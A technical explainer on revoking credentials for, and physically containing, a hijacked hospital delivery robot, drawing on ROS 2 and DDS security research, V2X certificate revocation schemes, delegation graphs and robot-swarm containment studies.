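The regulation comes close to requiring heartbeats. Remote-controlled machinery must stop automatically if it detects no validation signal within a specified time. The regulation doesn't set this time limit, so the manufacturer has to justify it through its risk assessment. It's less clear whether the stop requirement covers a robot that drives itself while an operator only supervises. For machinery in general, losing the communication link must not lead to a hazardous situation or prevent the machine from stopping after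 it receives a stop command.

Buyers should also check the emergency stop themselves, because the regulation's general section on stopping, which covers emergency stops, doesn't apply to a mobile machine's travelling function. Separate rules require safe braking and, for autonomous machines, an enclosed area, obstacle detection or both. A hospital that wants the red button on robot 17 to meet ISO 13850 should therefore put that in the purchase contract. Operators of drones, driverless cars and military robots generally need to look at other laws, because the regulation excludes most of those machines.

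For a compromised robot, one of the most useful requirements is that control systems withstand, where appropriate to the circumstances and risks, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" to create a hazard. A safety controller that anyone could reprogram with a default password, like the one on the MiR-100, would be very hard to reconcile with this requirement. EN 50742, a European standard that would give makers a detailed way to meet it, has reached its final draft, according to IBF Solutions.

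## Revoking credentials in a running fleet

An intruder who copied robot 17's private key can still use the key from another computer after the robot has stopped. To shut the intruder out, the operator has to tell every machine that might accept robot 17's credentials that they have been revoked. Those machines then have to close any session already open under robot 17's name, a step designers more easily overlook.

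### Two revocation lists

In the New Command and Control System (NC2S), which Rebolo and colleagues designed for Portuguese army vehicles, a certificate authority gives every ground station and vehicle a certificate, and a commander signs a separate permission for each link between two of them. Each permission contains both parties' public keys, the operations it allows, and its start and expiry times.

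Certificates and permissions each have their own revocation list.

| | Certificate list | Permission list |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs it | The CA | The commander |
| What it contains | Serial numbers of revoked certificates | Hashes of revoked permissions |
| Effect | The station or vehicle loses all its connections | One link closes and the others stay open |
| Hospital equivalent | Removing robot 17 from the fleet | Barring robot 17 from the pharmacy hatch |

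A station or vehicle that receives a new list goes through these steps:

1. It verifies the signature of the CA or the commander.
2. It checks that the list has not expired.
3. It checks that the list is newer than the one it has stored.
4. It replaces the stored list and broadcasts the new one to others.
5. It closes every open session whose certificate or permission is on the list.

Without the third step, an intruder could undo a revocation by sending out an old list that doesn't include robot 17. The fifth step is necessary because revoking a certificate wouldn't end an open session. The two parties exchange certificates only when they connect, then agree on session keys and use those to authenticate messages. Renewing the session keys wouldn't end the session either, because NC2S derives the new keys from the same shared secret and a fresh random number, and an intruder who controls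 one end of the link can do the same.

Before accepting a new connection, each party also checks that it holds an unexpired revocation list. The commander therefore distributes empty lists before the mission, because a missing list could otherwise be mistaken for an empty one.

When identities and permissions have separate signers, an operator can withdraw a robot's permissions without waiting for the CA. In NC2S, the CA is physically isolated, but the commander is part of the mission and can sign a permission list immediately. In the hospital, the key for identities may be in a safe when the alarm goes off at 3 am. The night operator could withdraw all of robot 17's permissions and revoke its certificate when the keyholder arrives. Until then, robot 17 could still connect to any machine that checks only identity. The X.509 certificate standard lets a CA delegate the signing of revocation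 lists to a separate key, which would avoid the wait, but the hospital should check that its robots and controllers accept lists signed this way.

### How fast NC2S revokes a permission

Rebolo and colleagues built a prototype from four computers, with a tablet standing in for the vehicle. They ran each test seven times over Wi-Fi, and seven more times with military radios linking the commander to the ground stations. The radios carried only about 5 kilobits a second. The link to the vehicle stayed on Wi-Fi.

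The tests covered two ways of transferring control of a vehicle from one ground station to another. The commander can revoke the first station's permission and connect the second station. If both are already connected, the commander can instead issue new permissions that give control to the second and limit the first to monitoring.

| Method | All Wi-Fi | With a radio link |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke one permission and connect the new station | 275 to 304 ms | 1.20 to 1.82 s |
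| Change both stations' permissions | 49 to 87 ms | 0.97 to 1.84 s |

The researchers calculated both ends of these ranges from average times. The lower figure assumes that the two parts of a handover happen simultaneously, and the upper figure assumes that one follows the other, so the gap between them is the length of the shorter part. In the first method, that part is the revocation, which took about 29 ms on Wi-Fi and 0.62 seconds with the radio link. Connecting the new station took most of the handover time, and a hospital doesn't need to do that if it only wants to shut robot 17 out.

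Changing permissions was clearly faster on Wi-Fi, but delays on the radio link removed most of that advantage. Changing permissions also leaves the first station connected, so it is a poor choice if that station is compromised.

The researchers didn't measure how long the operator takes, which could easily exceed all of these figures. Tests on four computers are also weak evidence about a fleet of 40 robots or about long lists. If each hash takes 32 bytes, a list of 1,000 revoked permissions would need about 51 seconds to cross a link of 5 kilobits a second. NC2S keeps its lists short by dropping expired entries.

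Still, the results suggest that the 660 seconds of delivery and enforcement in the hospital example are avoidable. If the fleet manager sent out each new list immediately and the controllers closed the affected sessions on receipt, exposure through robot 17's credentials would fall from 810 seconds to 152, even if each step took a second. That is about as long as it takes to stop the robot. This estimate assumes that the list reaches the controllers, which an intruder may try to prevent.

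### Why old permissions still worked in ROS 2

In their 2022 paper *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, Deng, Xu and colleagues described two ways a robot could keep permissions that its owner had withdrawn. They started with more than 500,000 lines of ROS 2 code and identified 23 functions critical to communication between programs. They then built a formal model from these functions, with two programs and two topics.

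They then expressed six security requirements as logical formulas. One was that a program's actual right to publish on a topic must always match the owner's current policy. They used a model checker, which is software that explores the states a model can reach, to search for sequences of events that would break a requirement. This method is good at finding faults but can't prove that there are no others. The researchers found four vulnerabilities this way, two of which concern revocation.

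When an owner changed a robot's permissions, ROS 2 replaced the signed permission file with a new one but didn't revoke the old one. OMG's *Avoid sending permissions as part of Authentication Handshake* explains that programs present their own permission files when they connect. A robot that still had an earlier file could therefore regain the rights in it, because the signature was still valid.

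The second was that a program loaded its permissions only when it started, so changes didn't take effect until it restarted. The robot controlled its own restarts, so a compromised robot could keep its old permissions by not restarting.

Both vulnerabilities exist because revoking a robot's permission requires that robot's cooperation. Deng and colleagues confirmed them in simulations of an airport and a campus, and with three small physical robots in a warehouse set-up. In the airport, a cleaning robot kept access to the doors of areas it had finished cleaning and could shut them on other robots. In the warehouse set-up, a robot misused old permissions to report false positions, and another robot drove into walls if its obstacle avoidance was switched off. With obstacle avoidance on, it stopped working instead, which would be much safer in a hospital corridor.

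The researchers suggested two direct remedies. Whenever a robot's permissions change, the owner can replace its certificate and revoke the old one, or make every program leave the system and rejoin. Rejoining is disruptive. If one robot in a fleet of 40 lost access to a door, all 40 would have to reconnect. Replacing the certificate affects only one robot, but the new certificate should carry a new name. ROS 2's permission files refer to the name in the certificate, so an old file would still match a new certificate with the same name.

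Deng and colleagues also built a more thorough defence. The sender encrypts each message for the recipients on the owner's list, and each recipient checks that the sender's key is on the list. A robot then gains nothing by keeping an old permission file, because the other robots check the list. When the researchers repeated their physical tests with this defence, the attacks no longer worked. The defence doesn't stop a robot from flooding the network, and it works only if the other robots have the updated list.

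These findings are partly dated, because the three ROS 2 versions the researchers examined are out of support. The ROS 2 developers acknowledged the problems and added instructions for revoking certificates by hand, but at the time of the paper there was no complete automatic fix.

### Changing shared keys

ROS 2 has supported revocation lists since its Humble release in 2022. Canonical's *ROS 2 Humble security, a tour of the new and improved features* explains that an owner can include a list in an enclave, a group of programs that share one key. Other programs can then refuse a compromised robot when it next tries to connect, but the list doesn't necessarily end existing connections.

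ROS 2 usually passes messages through separate software that follows the Object Management Group's Data Distribution Service (DDS) standard. RTI, which makes a commercial version of DDS called Connext, warns that an owner who revokes a certificate must also close every channel created with it.

Closing a channel to one robot is harder when several robots share its key. Suppose the fleet manager broadcasts corridor closures to all 40 robots and encrypts them with one session key. It can ignore messages from robot 17, but robot 17 can still receive and decrypt the broadcasts. If the same key also authenticates the messages, an intruder on robot 17 could forge a corridor closure that appears to come from the fleet manager.

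The solution is to change the key for everyone else:

1. The fleet manager generates a new key.
2. It sends the key to each of the other 39 robots over a protected channel that robot 17 can't read.
3. It starts using the new key, and the 39 robots stop accepting messages protected with the old one.

The main decision is how long to wait before the third step. If the network loses 1 percent of messages independently, the chance that all 39 robots receive the key at the first attempt is 0.99³⁹, or about 68 percent. Switching immediately would leave at least one uncompromised robot without the new key about a third of the time. Sending every key twice raises the chance of success to 99.6 percent. While the fleet manager waits, robot 17 can still read the broadcasts and possibly forge them. After a compromise, it therefore makes sense to set a short deadline, perhaps two seconds, and let any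 robot that missed the key request it.

OMG's *Provide mechanism for changing the session keys* (2023) records that DDS-Security, the security part of DDS, needed a way to change session keys that worked across different makers' software. Version 1.2 added one, called key revisions. OMG announced that version in July 2024, and its *DDS Security* (2026) gives February 2026 as the formal adoption date.

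### What current software supports

Connext uses key revisions to remove a robot from a running system. According to RTI's *Previous Releases*, version 7.5 extended removal to systems that include other makers' DDS software. It also added the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which lets a program check with a server whether a certificate is still valid. Version 7.6 turned key revisions on by default.

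Connext 7.6 also fixed a problem much like the one in ROS 2, where running programs kept old permissions. According to RTI's *What's New in 7.6.0 EAR*, Connext now removes a program from the system when its permissions expire, and lets running programs renew their permissions. RTI released 7.6 for development only, but has since released version 7.7 with long-term support (*Connext Professional 7.7 LTS is now available for download*).

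The drawback of key revisions is that a program with them enabled can't connect to one without them, according to RTI's example of removing compromised participants. A hospital that enables them on 30 new robots could cut off ten older ones, so it should plan the upgrade for the whole fleet.

DDS-Security has no standard way for a running system to replace expiring certificates and permissions across different makers' software, according to OMG's *DDS Security — Open Issues*. A June 2025 proposal, OMG's *Support dynamic certificates and permissions*, would add one in version 1.3. It includes standard settings that would let an owner make revocation lists and OCSP required, automatic or ignored. It also adds functions for rechecking certificates' status and accepting updated permissions. The proposal was still open in December 2025.

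Support for revocation in Fast DDS and Cyclone DDS, two open-source options for ROS 2, is less certain. The manual for Cyclone DDS 0.10.5, an older version that Debian distributes, explains what a revocation list is, but that explanation doesn't establish that the software enforces one or closes open sessions. A hospital using either product should test the exact version it runs. It can connect a spare robot, revoke its certificate, and check whether its messages still get through, then restart the robot and check again. If the robot loses access only after the restart, the software checks the list for new connections but leaves existing sessions open.

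### How much to revoke

Revoking too much can be almost as disruptive as the compromise. If the intruder may have copied robot 17's private key, the hospital should revoke the robot's certificate. But it makes more sense to withdraw only a department's authorisation to send robots to the pharmacy if that is all that needs to stop.

Revocation gets complicated when one party passes its authority to another. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) studies this problem for AI agents, which are programs that assign work to one another. Suppose the hospital authorises its pharmacy and its linen service to use lift A. Both delegate that right to the same scheduling program, which passes it on to a contractor's robot. If the hospital withdraws the pharmacy's delegation to the scheduler, the scheduler and the robot should keep their access, because the linen service still authorises them.

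VERA represents the delegations as a graph G, with an arrow, or edge, from each party to the one it authorises. A party has authority if an unbroken path of arrows leads to it from a trusted starting point, which is the hospital in this example. When the owner withdraws edge e, the parties that lose authority are:

T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

Here reach(G) is the set of parties that have a path, and the backslash means "except", so T(e) contains the parties that had a path before the withdrawal and have none afterwards.

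Simpler rules can revoke too much or too little. A rule that revokes everything downstream of the withdrawn delegation would cut off the scheduler and the contractor's robot even though the linen service still authorises both. If only the pharmacy had authorised the scheduler, the scheduler and the robot should both lose access, but a rule that uses only the hospital's own records would leave the robot's access in place.

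When several delegations are withdrawn at once, the software should remove all of their edges from the graph and then calculate who still has a path. Suppose the hospital withdraws both the pharmacy's and the linen service's delegations. Software that checks each withdrawal separately against the original graph finds that neither removes anyone's access, because the other route is still there. Both the scheduler and the contractor's robot would keep access that nobody now authorises. In 39,991 sets of withdrawals on random graphs, checking them separately missed at least one party that should have lost access about 21 percent of the time.

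Liu and colleagues also tested VERA on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building AI agents, and repeated each 20 times. In 320 withdrawals, a shared agent had another source of authority. VERA preserved the agent in all 320, while the downstream rule revoked it every time. VERA's perfect score is unsurprising because it calculates exactly what the study defines as correct, so the simpler rules' errors are more informative. Over 1,960 withdrawals, the downstream rule was right 35.7 percent of the time, and the rule limited to one organisation's records was right 49.0 percent of the time. Those percentages depend on the workflows the researchers chose, and none of the tests involved robots.

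The calculation is quick enough for a fleet. It took about 2 ms for a graph of 2,000 parties, and checking the signed evidence took just under half a second. However, under the formula, any one source of authority is enough. If the controlled-drugs room requires two approvals, losing one should end access, but the formula would wrongly preserve it. VERA also relies on other software to deliver revocations.

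Liu and colleagues consider it appropriate to revoke all of a holder's permissions when their key is stolen. The hospital should therefore withdraw every authorisation that robot 17 has received or given, even those that came from departments with no security problem. It can then use VERA's formula to identify which other machines lose access. A machine that keeps its authority through another route may still need an inspection, because an intruder could have reached it through robot 17 even if its authorisation is valid.

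### The order of steps for robot 17

If the operator has good evidence that an intruder controls robot 17 and may have copied its key, a sensible order is:

1. Stop the robot through the receiver wired to its safety controller, and have a person or a camera confirm that it is standing still. This comes first because revocation may cut the fleet manager's normal connection to the robot.
2. Withdraw its mission token and all its other permissions, and send the list to the message broker and to the lift and door controllers. The operator can do this without the CA's key.
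3. Revoke its certificate and send out the new certificate list.
4. Close all its open sessions. If the operator did this before revoking the certificate, the intruder could simply reconnect.
5. Change every key that robot 17 shared with other robots. This has to follow the revocation, or the system may send the new keys to robot 17 as well.
6. Withdraw any authorisations that robot 17 gave to other machines, and calculate the effects together.
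7. Ask every controller which list it now holds, and resend the new one to any that are out of date.

If the keyholder is 20 minutes away, the operator shouldn't wait for step 3. The broker and the controllers can immediately block robot 17's name in their own settings and close its sessions, and the certificate list can follow.

Step 7 can also produce new evidence. Once staff have switched off robot 17's computer, nothing should be trying to connect under its name. If a lift controller then refuses a connection from "robot 17", someone else may have a copy of its key.

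## Limiting how long a revoked robot stays trusted

Revoking robot 17's certificate has no effect at lift B until the lift's controller receives the new revocation list. If the list never arrives, the robot can keep calling the lift until its certificate expires, which may be a year away. An intruder could block the list by jamming the controller's radio link or flooding the network just after the alarm.

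To a controller, an attack that blocks messages looks the same as a broken cable or a crashed server, so any rule for how it handles outages also applies during such an attack. The hospital has to decide in advance how long a controller may keep trusting robots without fresh information.

### Four ways to keep controllers up to date

The fleet manager can push each new revocation list to the controllers. A controller can instead check a robot's certificate with a server at every request, or poll the server at regular intervals and store the result. The remaining option is to give robots short-lived credentials, which expire unless the server renews them.

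| Method | Longest delay if messages get through | Longest delay if an intruder blocks them | If the central server is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed list | Time to send the list | Until the stored list or the certificate expires | Robots keep working, but nobody can revoke anything |
| Check at every request | One exchange of messages | None if the controller then refuses; no limit if it accepts | The controller refuses every robot or accepts every robot |
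| Polling | One polling interval | Until the stored answer expires | Robots keep working until the stored answer expires |
| Short-lived credential | Its lifetime | Its lifetime | Robots lose access one by one as their credentials expire |

A revocation list pushed to controllers works quickly when it gets through, but it gives the weakest protection against blocked delivery. An expiry date on the list helps, provided that controllers refuse all robots once their list expires.

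Checking a robot's status at every request removes nearly all the delay but makes every door depend on the server. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (Yoshizawa et al., 2022) points out that online status checks don't solve the problem of late revocation lists for cars, because a car can't count on having a connection. In the hospital, a two-minute server restart would shut all 40 robots out of every door and lift. Letting robots through whenever the server fails to answer would avoid that, but an intruder could then defeat a revocation by blocking the answer.

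### Polling every five seconds

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) measured how quickly polling takes effect. Its broker controls the changes AI agents make to cloud systems. The agents hold no credentials for making changes. For each change, the broker checks a signed approval and then obtains a temporary credential to carry it out.

Each approval includes the revocation epoch, a number that was current when the approval was signed. To revoke approvals, the operator raises the number, and the broker refuses any approval with a lower one. The broker fetched the current number every 5 seconds. After the number changed, the broker took 2.6 seconds on average, and at most 5.2 seconds, to refuse all the old approvals. This is about as expected, because a change at a random moment waits 2.5 seconds on average for the next fetch.

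The broker's stored number also expires after 5 seconds. In 1,000 simulated cases where the broker lost contact with the server, the broker refused every request after the number expired.

The 5.2 seconds applies only to new actions. Temporary credentials that the broker had already obtained lasted 60 seconds on one platform and 900 seconds on the other, so a leaked one could stay usable for up to 15 minutes, though only for a narrow task. If the hospital used an epoch number to cancel robot 17's mission, it would also cancel the other 39 robots' missions. Polling for a list of individual credentials would avoid this.

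The load is small for a hospital. If 20 lift and door controllers each polled every 5 seconds, the server would handle four requests a second. Polling at that rate would also cut the delivery time assumed earlier for robot 17's revocation from 60 seconds to about 5. But He and Yu warn that the load becomes significant with thousands of brokers.

The polling interval and the life of the stored answer can differ. The linen store's controller could poll every 5 seconds but keep its last answer for ten minutes. A revocation would then normally take effect within 5 seconds, or within ten minutes if an intruder blocked the polls. A server outage of a few minutes wouldn't stop deliveries. For the pharmacy hatch, the hospital might accept more interruptions and let the answer expire after ten seconds.

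### Credentials that expire unless renewed

With short-lived credentials, the operator revokes robot 17 by telling the server not to renew its credential. No message has to reach the lifts or doors. An intruder who blocks the robot's connection to the server gains nothing, because the credential expires anyway.

The idea is old in scientific computing. In *A Community Authorization Service for Group Collaboration*, Pearlman, Welch and colleagues describe a server that gave researchers credentials for shared files and computers. The credentials usually lasted a few hours, and the designers relied on this expiry instead of building a way to revoke them. If someone stole a user's credential, an administrator could remove the user from the server, but other computers would accept credentials already issued until they expired. The designers also recognised that the server was a single point of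 failure and planned to explore running copies of it.

A few hours may be acceptable for climate data, the test case, but it is a long time for an intruder to have access to a pharmacy.

### Choosing a lifetime

Let T be the lifetime of a credential. If robots renew only when their credentials expire, a revocation at a random moment finds a credential with anywhere from zero to T left. The robot therefore stays trusted for:

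- at most T
- on average T ÷ 2

However, a robot loses access at once if its credential expires during even a brief server outage. Robots can avoid this by renewing their credentials every T ÷ 2. Every credential then has at least T ÷ 2 left when an outage begins, so an outage shorter than T ÷ 2 locks out no robots. A revoked robot still stays trusted for at most T, but the average rises to 3T ÷ 4 because its credential has between T ÷ 2 and T left when it is revoked.

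The table compares two lifetimes for the hospital's 40 robots, assuming that they renew halfway through each lifetime, spread their renewals evenly and stay connected all day.

| | T = 10 minutes | T = 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time a revoked robot stays trusted | 10 minutes | 24 hours |
| Average time | 7.5 minutes | 18 hours |
| Outage that locks out no robots | Under 5 minutes | Under 12 hours |
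| Robots locked out by the end of an 8-minute outage | About 24 | 0 |
| Renewals by the whole fleet each day | 11,520 | 80 |

Even 11,520 renewals a day is only one every 7.5 seconds, so the main drawback of a short lifetime is lost work during outages. If the server is down for 30 minutes once a month and T is ten minutes, the average robot has 7.5 minutes left when the outage begins and is locked out for the other 22.5. The fleet loses 900 robot-minutes, which at the earlier figure of $50 per ten-minute pause comes to $4,500 an outage, or $108,000 over two years.

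The benefit of ten-minute credentials depends on how often faster methods fail. Suppose a compromise happens once every two years and could cause $500,000 of harm, and the intruder blocks the pushed list one time in ten. The credentials would then save at most $50,000 on average over two years, less than half their cost.

A lifetime slightly over one hour is better here. No robot would lose access in a 30-minute outage, and an intruder who blocked the list would have about an hour instead of a day. In general, T should be just over twice the longest outage that the fleet needs to work through.

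The hospital can also give different permissions different lifetimes. Robot 17's permission for the pharmacy hatch could last ten minutes, while its permission for ordinary lifts could last an hour. In an outage of more than ten minutes, staff would have to carry controlled drugs by hand, but the robots could keep delivering linen for up to an hour.

The average times in the table are too low if an intruder can renew at any time. Someone who renews every few seconds always has nearly the full lifetime, T, left, so the hospital should either plan for T or have the server refuse renewals until half the lifetime has passed.

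Expiry also depends on the controller's clock. A door controller whose clock is 20 minutes slow accepts a ten-minute credential for 30 minutes. The controller should get the time from a source it can authenticate, and it should close each session when the credential that opened it expires. Frequent renewals require a signing key on a running server, which is a good reason to put the short lifetime on permissions and keep the certificate authority's key offline.

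### How American and European cars handle revocation

Connected cars have the same problem, but their connections are much less reliable. They broadcast signed messages about their speed and position, which other cars use to avoid collisions. Each car switches between temporary certificates, called pseudonyms, to make it harder to track.

*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018) describes the American scheme. Each pseudonym certificate is valid for one week, and a car has at least 20 for each week. It may carry up to three years' supply, which is at least 3,120 certificates. The scheme uses active revocation, in which an authority sends other cars a list of whom to reject.

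Each revoked car's list entry contains two numbers, called linkage seeds, because listing its thousands of certificates would be impractical. Other cars can use the seeds to calculate all the revoked car's pseudonyms from the week of revocation onwards, but not those from earlier weeks, so its past journeys stay private. The designers expect each car to have room for at least 10,000 entries, or about 400 kilobytes.

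The European standards use passive revocation, in which the authority stops giving the revoked car new pseudonyms and does not send cars a revocation list. Keyfactor's *C-ITS ECA Overview* notes that the European rules disable certificate fields that the American scheme uses to link a certificate to the right revocation list.

Passive revocation is simpler, but the car stays trusted until the certificates it already holds expire. According to Yoshizawa et al., this can take seven days if the car holds one week's supply, and much longer if it holds more. *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016) cites an industry recommendation to load about 1,500 pseudonyms for a year. Passive revocation would suit that supply very poorly, because a revoked car could stay trusted for up to a year.

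Active revocation is faster when the list arrives, but researchers disagree about how often it will arrive in time. *Secure Vehicular Communication Systems* (2009) found that roadside transmitters a few kilometres apart could deliver lists of hundreds of kilobytes during an average commute. *Scalable & Resilient Vehicle-Centric Certificate Revocation List Distribution in Vehicular Communication Systems* (2020) warns that delivering a full list can take longer than a vehicle's trip. Whether a list arrives in time depends largely on its size and the number of transmitters.

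Compression helps, at a price. In *SALT-V* (2025), roadside transmitters broadcast the revocation data as a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a listed item but sometimes matches an unlisted one. They typically do this once a second, together with the time. The size of the filter in bits is:

size = −n × ln(p) ÷ (ln 2)²

Here n is the number of revoked certificates and p is the chance that a valid certificate matches the filter by mistake. For 10,000 revoked certificates and p = 0.001, the filter takes about 18 kilobytes, but cars would wrongly reject one valid certificate in 1,000.

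*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) points out that a car can still drive past a compromised one and out of radio range before the revocation arrives. It suggests shorter certificate lifetimes, faster distribution of revocations, or live blocklists from roadside transmitters, all of which would probably require changes to the American scheme.

Revoking certificates is much easier for a hospital. Its robots don't need privacy from the hospital, so each can have one certificate. Even a revocation list containing all 40 robots would take only 1,280 bytes, at 32 bytes an entry. The American designers acknowledged that frequent renewal could replace lists, but doubted that cars would connect often enough. Hospital robots usually do, so a hospital can combine pushed lists with short certificate lifetimes.

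### Self-revocation

Another approach is to have the revoked vehicle disable its own keys. *Secure Vehicular Communication Systems* describes an early version, in which the authority sends a signed "kill" command to a security module in the car. If an intruder blocks the command, the authority has to use revocation lists instead. *Formal Analysis of V2X Revocation Protocols* (2017) explains that putting such commands in heartbeats would protect against blocking, but its proofs don't cover heartbeats or time.

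*Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials* (Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to guarantee a limit on how long a revoked vehicle stays trusted. Each vehicle has a trusted component, a protected processor that holds its keys and signs its messages. An intruder may control the rest of the vehicle's computer. The component has no reliable clock, so it gets the time from signed heartbeats, each containing a timestamp and a short list of credentials to revoke.

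When a heartbeat arrives, the component:

1. verifies the authority's signature
2. rejects the heartbeat if it is older than the component's own time by more than a set tolerance, Tv
3. moves its own time forward to match the heartbeat
4. stops signing messages if one of its credentials is on the list, and may also delete its keys

The component puts its own time on every message it signs, and other vehicles reject messages that are more than Tv old. If an intruder blocks the heartbeats, the component's time stops advancing and its messages soon become too old to accept. If the component later receives a message stamped more than Tv ahead of its own time, it revokes itself.

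To find the longest possible delay, suppose the authority revokes robot 17 at time t. The worst case for the hospital is that the robot's component has just received a heartbeat stamped t that doesn't yet name it, and the intruder blocks every later one. Then:

- the robot can't sign a message with a timestamp later than t
- a receiver accepts such a message until the receiver's own time reaches t + Tv
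- the receiver's time may be up to Tv behind, so the real time may by then be t + 2Tv

longest revocation time = 2Tv

With a tolerance of 30 seconds, revocation takes at most 60 seconds. The second 30 seconds is needed only because receivers' clocks may be slow. If a lift controller's clock were never more than one second slow, the controller would reject robot 17 within 31 seconds.

### What the researchers proved and simulated

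Scopelliti and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for verifying security protocols, to prove that no receiver accepts a revoked vehicle's messages once the receiver's own time has passed t + Tv. The proof holds for any value of Tv and against an attacker who can delay, drop and replay messages but can't break the cryptography. The full limit of 2Tv follows from the assumption that honest receivers are never more than Tv behind. For a version where the components have trusted clocks, they proved the 2Tv limit directly, assuming that the clocks agree perfectly.

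They also proved that a credential can come off the list after Tv, because by then any fresh heartbeat would make the revoked component disable itself, whether or not the heartbeat listed it. This keeps the list short. In a statistical model with 800 credentials, the list had fewer than 17 entries 99.99 percent of the time, even when attackers made up a fifth of the network.

The researchers then simulated 400 vehicles, 10 percent of them malicious, for two hours with a tolerance of 30 seconds. They set the network to deliver only 20 percent of heartbeats on time. When revoked vehicles passed on their heartbeats normally, the median time to revocation was 17 seconds. When they dropped every heartbeat that named them, the median rose to 32 seconds, and 99 percent of revocations took effect within 40 seconds. Having receivers also check the list lowered the median from 32 seconds to 20. These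 figures exclude vehicles that had stopped sending accepted messages before the authority revoked them.

Encrypting the heartbeats made evasion harder still, because an intruder couldn't see which ones to drop. Revocation then rarely took longer than 30 seconds.

### Outages and trusted hardware

The tolerance involves the same trade-off as a credential's lifetime. Scopelliti and colleagues list the need for continuous connectivity as a limitation, since a vehicle offline for longer than Tv has to authenticate itself to the authority again. With a 30-second tolerance, robot 17 would lose its credentials if it spent 40 seconds in a basement with no signal. The hospital should therefore allow a much longer gap here than for the heartbeats whose loss stops a robot's motors, because a stopped robot can restart when the signal returns.

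An outage of the authority could be worse. In the version without trusted clocks, every component's time would stop together, so the vehicles could keep accepting one another's messages. But if the authority came back after more than Tv and sent the real time, every component would be too far behind and would revoke itself. Scopelliti and colleagues allow the authority to use a counter instead of the real time, which would avoid this if the counter resumed where it stopped. With trusted clocks, every vehicle would lose its credentials during the outage, as soon as Tv had passed since its last heartbeat.

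The proof of the time limit also assumes that an intruder can't extract the trusted component's keys or change the time it puts on messages. The researchers exclude physical attacks, such as tampering with the chip's voltage, and attacks that infer keys from side effects such as timing. Someone who extracted robot 17's private key could sign messages with any timestamp, and the 2Tv limit would no longer apply.

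*Efficient, Scalable, and Resilient Vehicle-Centric Certificate Revocation List Distribution in VANETs* (2018) objected to earlier self-revocation schemes because an intruder could stop the order from reaching the security module, and argued that other vehicles still needed a revocation list. The 2024 design largely answers the first objection, but a list is still needed if an intruder has extracted the key. Even if its robots can disable their own keys, the hospital should keep sending revocation lists to its lift and door controllers, so that they can refuse robot 17 without relying on hardware inside it.

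## Containing a robot that ignores orders

Revoking a robot's credentials tells other machines to reject its messages, but it doesn't stop the robot's motors. If an intruder has reprogrammed both robot 17's safety controller and its main computer, the robot may ignore every stop command. The operator then has to rely on barriers outside the robot.

| Barrier | What the hospital needs beforehand | How it can endanger people |
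|---|---|---|
| Doors | Powered doors whose controllers check credentials | A closing door may shut someone in with the robot |
| Lifts | Lifts that can refuse a robot and skip a floor | Patients and staff lose a lift |
| Network isolation | Wi-Fi access points that can block one device | The operator loses the robot's reports and any remaining control over it |
| Other robots | Robots that check revocation lists, and a way to close routes | Diverted robots may crowd another corridor |
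| Chargers | Chargers that the operator can switch off remotely | The robot may run out of power in a fire door |
| People | Trained staff and a switch that disconnects the battery | The robot may hit whoever approaches it |

### Doors and lifts

OSRF's *Doors* explains that only powered, remotely controllable doors can join Open-RMF. As with lifts, an adapter reverses any command that bypasses it. The adapter also blocks requests that might close the door on a robot or obstruct the robot's task. This is sensible in normal use, but if an operator shuts a door in front of robot 17, the adapter might reopen it. The hospital needs a containment command that overrides the adapter.

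A door can also let a robot through without accepting its credentials. The doors in the library that TRL-RMF describes have motion sensors as well as card readers, and a sensor that opens a door for anything that moves will open it for robot 17. Once the fleet system opens one of the library's doors, it stays open until it gets another command, and a door controller that has lost its connection ignores all commands. An intruder who opened a door and then disconnected its controller could therefore keep it open.

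The library's lift handles a lost connection better. In robot mode its buttons don't work, but if its controller loses contact with the server, the lift goes back to serving people. However, anyone can then call it to robot 17's floor, and the robot can drive in when the doors open. To contain the robot, the lift has to skip that floor, which the hospital would need to arrange with the lift's maker.

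Taking a lift out of service to contain a robot could do more harm than the robot would. When Siwek and Świetlicka simulated people and robots sharing one, two or four lifts, transport requests went unfinished only in runs with a single lift. The simulation left out ordinary passengers, so real waits could be longer.

Fire alarms also complicate containment. When one sounds, the library's lift goes to the first floor and keeps its doors open. The *RMF Systems Engineering Handbook* includes a test in which a robot parks in a designated safety spot, but a robot that ignores orders won't park there. Many buildings also unlock doors during a fire alarm, so an intruder could set off the alarm to free robot 17. Singapore Standards' *Data exchange between robots, lifts and automated doorways to enable autonomous operations* (2025) covers communication during fires and power cuts, and could be a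 starting point for a purchase contract.

### Networks, chargers and people

Blocking robot 17 from the Wi-Fi helps if the intruder is steering it over the hospital's network. It doesn't stop a harmful program already on the robot, or an intruder who reaches the robot over a separate mobile connection. Even an uncompromised robot may not stop at once, because under the VDA specification a disconnected robot drives on to the end of the part of its route already released to it.

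Switching off the chargers takes even longer to stop a robot. If a full battery lasts ten hours, robot 17 could drive for five hours on half a charge and cover 27 kilometres.

If other methods fail, staff have to stop the robot by hand. *On the Cyber-Physical Security of Commercial Indoor Delivery Robot Systems* (2024) found emergency stop buttons on all the robots it surveyed, but an intruder who has altered the safety controller may have disabled the button. If the button doesn't work, staff should use the battery switch, which should be within reach from behind the robot. Nobody should stand in the robot's path to stop it, because its scanner may no longer work.

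### Hemming in a robot with other robots

Other robots can keep their distance from robot 17 and discard its messages, and they might also be able to hold it in place. *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages* (Petruzziello, Fioravanti and Oliva, 2026) covers the case of a hijacked drone or robot whose collision avoidance still works. Because it moves away from anything nearby, other robots can steer it by positioning themselves around it.

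Suppose they want to keep it inside a circle of radius R, and the intruder can move it at most r in one step. They succeed for that step, whatever the intruder does, if:

distance from the centre after the push ≤ R − r

In the simulation, R was 1.15 and r was 0.07, so the push had to leave the robot within 1.08 of the centre. Five defenders surrounded one target. Each could move up to 0.20 per step, nearly three times as far as the intruder's command could move the target. A hospital's robots would not have this advantage over robot 17, which is as fast as they are.

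*Task-Oriented Formation Decision via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which six robots surrounded two outside attackers and brought them to a safe area in 68 seconds. At top speed, robot 17 could travel about 100 metres in that time.

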